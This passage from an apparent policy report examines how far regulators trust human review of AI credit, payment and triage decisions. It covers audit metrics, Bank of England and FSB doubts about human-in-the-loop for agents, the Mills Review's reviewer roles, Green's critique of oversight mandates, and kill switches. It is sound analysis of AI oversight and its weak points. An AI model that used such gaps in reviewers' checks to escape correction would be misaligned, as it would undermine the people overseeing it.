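An auditor who checks only that each refusal notice contains a reason can miss false reasons. When Earnest's employees refused an applicant, they had to choose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, the menu left out many of the real reasons, so employees picked others. Later, a model generated the reasons. When it failed to produce one, an employee had to work out why the lending model had refused the applicant, without any insight into how that model had reached its decision.

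Suppose two lenders each review 1,000 applications. At the first, reviewers complete 980 records and make 80 wrong decisions. At the second, they complete 850 records and make 30 wrong decisions.

| What the auditor counts as a pass | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| The record is complete | 98% | 85% |
| Experts agree with the decision | 92% | 97% |

The first lender has better records, but the second makes better decisions. The second lender's missing records still matter, because it can't show that anyone considered the application in 150 cases, and some of the people it refused may never get an accurate reason. A useful audit would report both the share of complete records and the share of correct decisions. A study of whether human review raises pass rates would have to use the share of correct decisions, since a lender without reviewers has no review records.

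## How far regulators trust human review

A regulator can require lenders to employ human reviewers without believing that the reviewers improve decisions. It may require them because applicants have a right to a person's attention, or because reviewers' notes help show that a lender controls its model. Neither reason depends on how many wrong recommendations the reviewers catch. "Trust" in human review can therefore mean that regulators require it, accept it as evidence of control, or think it works.

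The laws and guidance described earlier show where authorities require human review, but whether regulators think it works is harder to establish. No published survey or experiment seems to have measured their views, so the evidence is what they say and do.

### What regulators told a survey

The closest thing to a measure of regulators' trust in human review is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which draws on a survey of financial firms, AI vendors and about 130 regulators. The survey ran from October 2025 to January 2026, according to The Star's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026). Asked about the biggest risks of AI in finance, 42% of regulators named the loss of human oversight, compared with 55% of firms. The report highlights ten differences between the two groups, and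 this is the only one where firms were more worried.

The 58% of regulators who didn't select loss of oversight in the survey don't necessarily trust human review. That option also covered "collective forgetting", in which staff lose the ability to do the work by hand. A regulator might have left it out because she thought reviewers were doing well, had never expected much of them, or was more worried about cyber-attacks.

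In the survey, 38% of regulators said the regulated firm should bear the main responsibility for harm from AI, compared with 18% of firms. Most financial regulators probably have little evidence of their own on whether human review works. Only 24% collect data on how firms are adopting AI, and 5% on discrimination or exclusion. The survey asked about eight kinds of data, none specifically about override rates or the share of errors that reviewers catch.

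### Doubts about agents and generative AI

The most quoted doubt about human review comes from Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England. In *Agents of change* (2026), a speech at a European Central Bank forum on 30 June, she said that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an AI agent was "unlikely to be realistic". Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described the speech as a possible shift from the Bank's position, held for years, that existing rules were enough to deal with AI.

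Breeden was talking about agents that trade in financial markets or make payments for consumers, not about credit scores. She was concerned that these agents will act at a scale and speed that people can't match. If an agent made 10,000 payments an hour and a person needed 30 seconds to check each one, the bank would need 84 people checking without a break. A loan application, by contrast, can wait for an analyst, and a referral band limits how many applications analysts see. For trading agents, Breeden suggested exploring market-wide limits, similar to the circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast.

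*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, a report by the trade publication Risk.net, describes another objection, raised by executives at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system. They consider human oversight of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, and want firms to make someone responsible for the whole process instead.

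This objection also concerns generative AI, but part of it applies to credit scoring. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 8% of creditworthy applicants from one group and 12% from another. Even a careful analyst who reads one file at a time has almost no chance of noticing the difference, because finding it requires comparing results across thousands of files.

The FSB still recommends human oversight. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) explains that it is among the 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that the FSB put out for consultation on 10 June. But The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the limits of human review at scale shaped these recommendations. The FSB can want people to oversee a system without expecting them to check everything it does.

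In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers. Its summary records that the rise of agentic AI "challenged" the idea of a human in the loop, and that several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what whole systems can do. These are the participants' views rather than the Bank's, and their companies would save money if regulators expected less review, though that doesn't make the views wrong.

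The other document is the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), which covers a 9 February meeting of experts from banks, technology companies and universities. Members thought that keeping a human in the loop would become harder as firms adopted AI agents and used them to deal with customers and markets, and they debated whether human oversight would be enough. One suggested that errors might become so hard to detect that firms would have to monitor the parts of a system in real time, not just its outputs. According to the minutes, members' views do not indicate future policy at the Bank or the FCA.

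Some supervisors still see people as essential. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's report describes Project Noor, in which the Bank for International Settlements, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the FCA are developing tools to help supervisors understand banks' AI models. At the project's workshops, supervisors and banks said that such tools should support human judgement and not replace it. The project aims to make oversight "meaningful, rather than perfunctory". Explanations may not achieve this. In the FCA's own experiment with consumers, fuller explanations made some errors harder to spot. The specialists who will use Noor's tools may do better, but the project should test the tools on models with known faults before anyone relies on them.

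### The Mills Review and the underwriter's role

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) deals more directly with lending. The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030, and he published his findings in July as advice to the FCA, not as its policy. The review sets out five roles a person can play as AI does more of the work. It also assesses how well the UK's Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives personally accountable for parts of a firm's business, would work for each role.

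| Person's role | Who does what | Effect on senior managers' accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person uses AI as a tool | The regime works effectively |
| Collaborator | The person and the AI work together | The regime works effectively |
| Consultant | The AI recommends and the person decides | The regime works effectively, but someone may need to challenge the AI's output |
| Approver | The AI prepares an action and the person authorises it | Overseeing the process becomes harder |
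| Observer | The AI acts within limits and the person monitors it | Meaningful human control becomes difficult to demonstrate |

This report's definition of human review includes both consulting a system's output before making a decision and approving a decision the system has prepared. At one bank, an analyst might see a score and decide whether to lend. At another, the system might draft a refusal letter that goes out only when an analyst presses "send". Both analysts can change the outcome, but Mills expects more difficulty with the second arrangement.

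His lending example shows how unclear these roles can be. Under "consultant", AI recommends decisions on small-business and specialist loans, while underwriters "guide edge cases". Suppose 150 of 1,000 applications are edge cases. If underwriters also decide the other 850, the lender has full human review. If they never see those 850, the lender has a referral band, and for most applicants the underwriter is at best an observer. A regulator told that underwriters act as consultants should ask how many application files they open.

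Mills also distinguishes autonomy from automation. When a lender that already assesses loan applications automatically replaces its old model with an AI, the person's role doesn't change. Much of credit scoring therefore isn't part of the shift he describes, because people had long since left those decisions to software.

Mills is cautious about whether oversight works. He calls it important but "not a simple safeguard", because reviewers may have too many cases, lack the right information or accept the model's output too readily. A firm will have to specify what the reviewer is supposed to do, what information she receives, when she can intervene, and how it records her challenges and passes them on, rather than just point to a person in the loop.

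A lender could meet these expectations with documents alone, but Mills also recommends that the FCA expect firms to keep testing their systems after deployment and to show how their controls operate. If firms tested their reviewers too, for example with seeded cases, the FCA could learn whether human review works. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expected the FCA to publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026.

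### When regulators rely on clinicians

Health regulators sometimes rely on a clinician's review instead of their own. The FDA, for example, exempts some decision-support software partly because a professional can check its advice, so it relies on clinicians to catch errors in software it has not examined.

The FDA is least willing to trust human review for urgent decisions, such as those in emergency triage. Triage nurses can override an AI tool, but the FDA doesn't assume they have time to check the basis for its recommendations.

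In 2021 the UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), jointly published *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* with the FDA and Health Canada. One of its ten guiding principles is that when a device has a human in the loop, developers should focus on how well the person and the model perform together, not only on the model by itself. The principles aren't binding, but this focus is right, because a company that showed only that its triage model was 90% accurate would not have shown what happens when tired nurses use it.

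Professional bodies tend to write about responsibility. The American Nurses Association's 2022 position statement on AI describes the technology as adding to a nurse's knowledge and skill, not replacing them, and holds nurses accountable for their practice even when technology fails. Nurses are therefore expected not to follow bad suggestions blindly, but the statement gives them no more time to recognise them. A hospital could also use it to blame a nurse for an error she had little chance of catching.

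Utah's officials tie review to results more closely than most regulators do. In the acne pilot described earlier, they trust doctors enough to use them as the standard for judging the AI, but they regard doctors' approval of every prescription as temporary.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules on human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and found that they rest on an assumption their authors had not tested, which is that people can oversee algorithms effectively. His argument has four steps:

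1. The policies rely on people to notice when an algorithm is wrong or biased and to correct it.
2. Research suggests that people can't do this reliably. They accept bad advice, reject good advice and add biases of their own.
3. The policies therefore provide much less protection than they promise.
4. Because they appear to provide protection, they make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, and for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for the harm.

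Green was writing about governments, but the argument also applies to lenders and hospitals. Suppose a lender's loan officers wrongly refuse 60 of every 1,000 creditworthy applicants, and a new model would wrongly refuse 100. The regulator would not accept the model alone, but accepts it with human review. The reviewers correct 20 of the 100 wrong refusals and introduce no new ones, so 80 remain. The review has improved on the model, but relying on it has left 20 more creditworthy applicants without a loan than before.

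If the loan officers had wrongly refused 90 applicants, the same model and reviewers would have helped ten people. So the objection depends on what the AI replaces and whether the regulator would have allowed it without a reviewer. It is strongest where the law allows the AI only with human review. In the EU and the UK, a hospital that uses AI in triage may be acting lawfully only because a nurse reviews the recommendation. If she catches almost none of the AI's errors, the hospital is allowed to use it because of a safeguard that barely protects patients. The objection is weaker for most UK lenders, which may now automate credit decisions openly if they provide the required safeguards.

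The second step is too strong as a general rule. The Joint Research Centre's experiment supports it, since a biased model still influenced professionals' choices. But suppliers who could adjust a model's credit limits reduced their risk with obscure customers, and the triage nurses who agreed with the AI most often did better than the AI alone. People can sometimes do what these policies expect, but it is a mistake to assume that they will without looking at the particular reviewers, cases and working conditions.

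Green would therefore require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case before it went ahead. A bank supervisor could adopt the evidence requirement without the public review, by asking a lender for its reviewers' results on seeded cases before accepting their work as a control.

### What a person can do besides catch errors

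One reply to Green is that a person has to answer for the decision, because a model can't be fired or explain itself to a court. Mills argues that personal accountability could deter firms from pursuing growth at all costs and treating fines as a business expense.

This is a good reason to have a named person in charge, but that person doesn't have to be a reviewer. Under the Senior Managers Regime, the accountable executive might never open a loan file. She has to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches, which could mean paying for better tests of the model instead of hiring more analysts. Making the reviewer accountable can even weaken accountability by turning the reviewer into the "moral crumple zone" described earlier.

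Another reply is that a person can listen. The parent on leave got a manual assessment because a caseworker understood that her lower income was temporary. A patient may tell a nurse something he would not type into a form. Being heard can also matter to people when it doesn't change the result, and a count of corrected errors doesn't measure that. But reviewers often don't talk to the person, as when an analyst spends 12 minutes reading an applicant's file. A lender that says it uses reviewers so that applicants are heard should let those reviewers call applicants.

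The third reply is that a person can stop the system. A reviewer who overrides a recommendation prevents harm in that case. Stopping the whole system is harder, because someone with the authority to act has to recognise that separate errors form a pattern. A shutdown can also do damage. Members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium questioned whether a kill switch might block payments across the financial system. A triage tool is safer to turn off, if the nurses can still triage well without it.

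These benefits are real, but they don't resolve the objection when a regulator has approved a system on the understanding that reviewers will catch its errors. They justify involving people for other purposes, which require different staff, powers and tests.

### Why customers' trust is different

Human involvement makes customers more willing to follow AI advice. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. The researchers built a machine learning model that recommended investments to the bank's advisers, who had the final say. The advisers changed the kind of advice customers would get, but its average quality stayed about the same.

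The researchers then approached customers in the bank's branches and gave them money to invest. Each customer made an initial choice, received advice and made a final choice. The researchers randomly assigned customers to one of three groups:

- The first received the AI's advice, labelled as such.
- The second received the advice that the adviser had settled on after seeing the AI's, and knew that both had played a part.
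- The third received the same kind of advice as the second, but the label mentioned only the human adviser.

Customers followed the advice more closely when they knew that a person had worked on it with the AI than when it came from the AI alone, especially for riskier investments. Labelling the joint advice as purely human made no significant difference, which suggests that customers weren't responding to the idea that a person and an AI together give better advice than either alone. Another experiment, conducted online, suggested that the reason was emotional trust, because people felt more comfortable with advice that a person had endorsed.

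The customers benefited because the advice was good. The same trust in bad advice would have cost them money. Suppose 50 of 100 customers follow advice from an AI and 60 follow it when an adviser has approved it. The ten additional customers gain if the advice is good and lose if it is bad. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that involving a person can reduce resistance to algorithmic advice "for better or worse".

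Regulators need to know which of these is happening. A friendly adviser can reasonably reassure a customer, but a regulator has to consider everyone the system affects, including people who never learn that it made a mistake about them. The customers in the experiment could also ignore the advice, while an applicant can't ignore a bank's refusal.

Customers' trust in human review could make a regulator's job harder. If applicants accept a refusal more readily because an analyst signed it, fewer may complain, and complaints are one of the main ways authorities find out about bad decisions. The experiment didn't test this, since it involved investment advice, not refusals. But if the effect carries over, a lender with ineffective reviewers could attract fewer complaints than one with no reviewers, even if both refused the same people.
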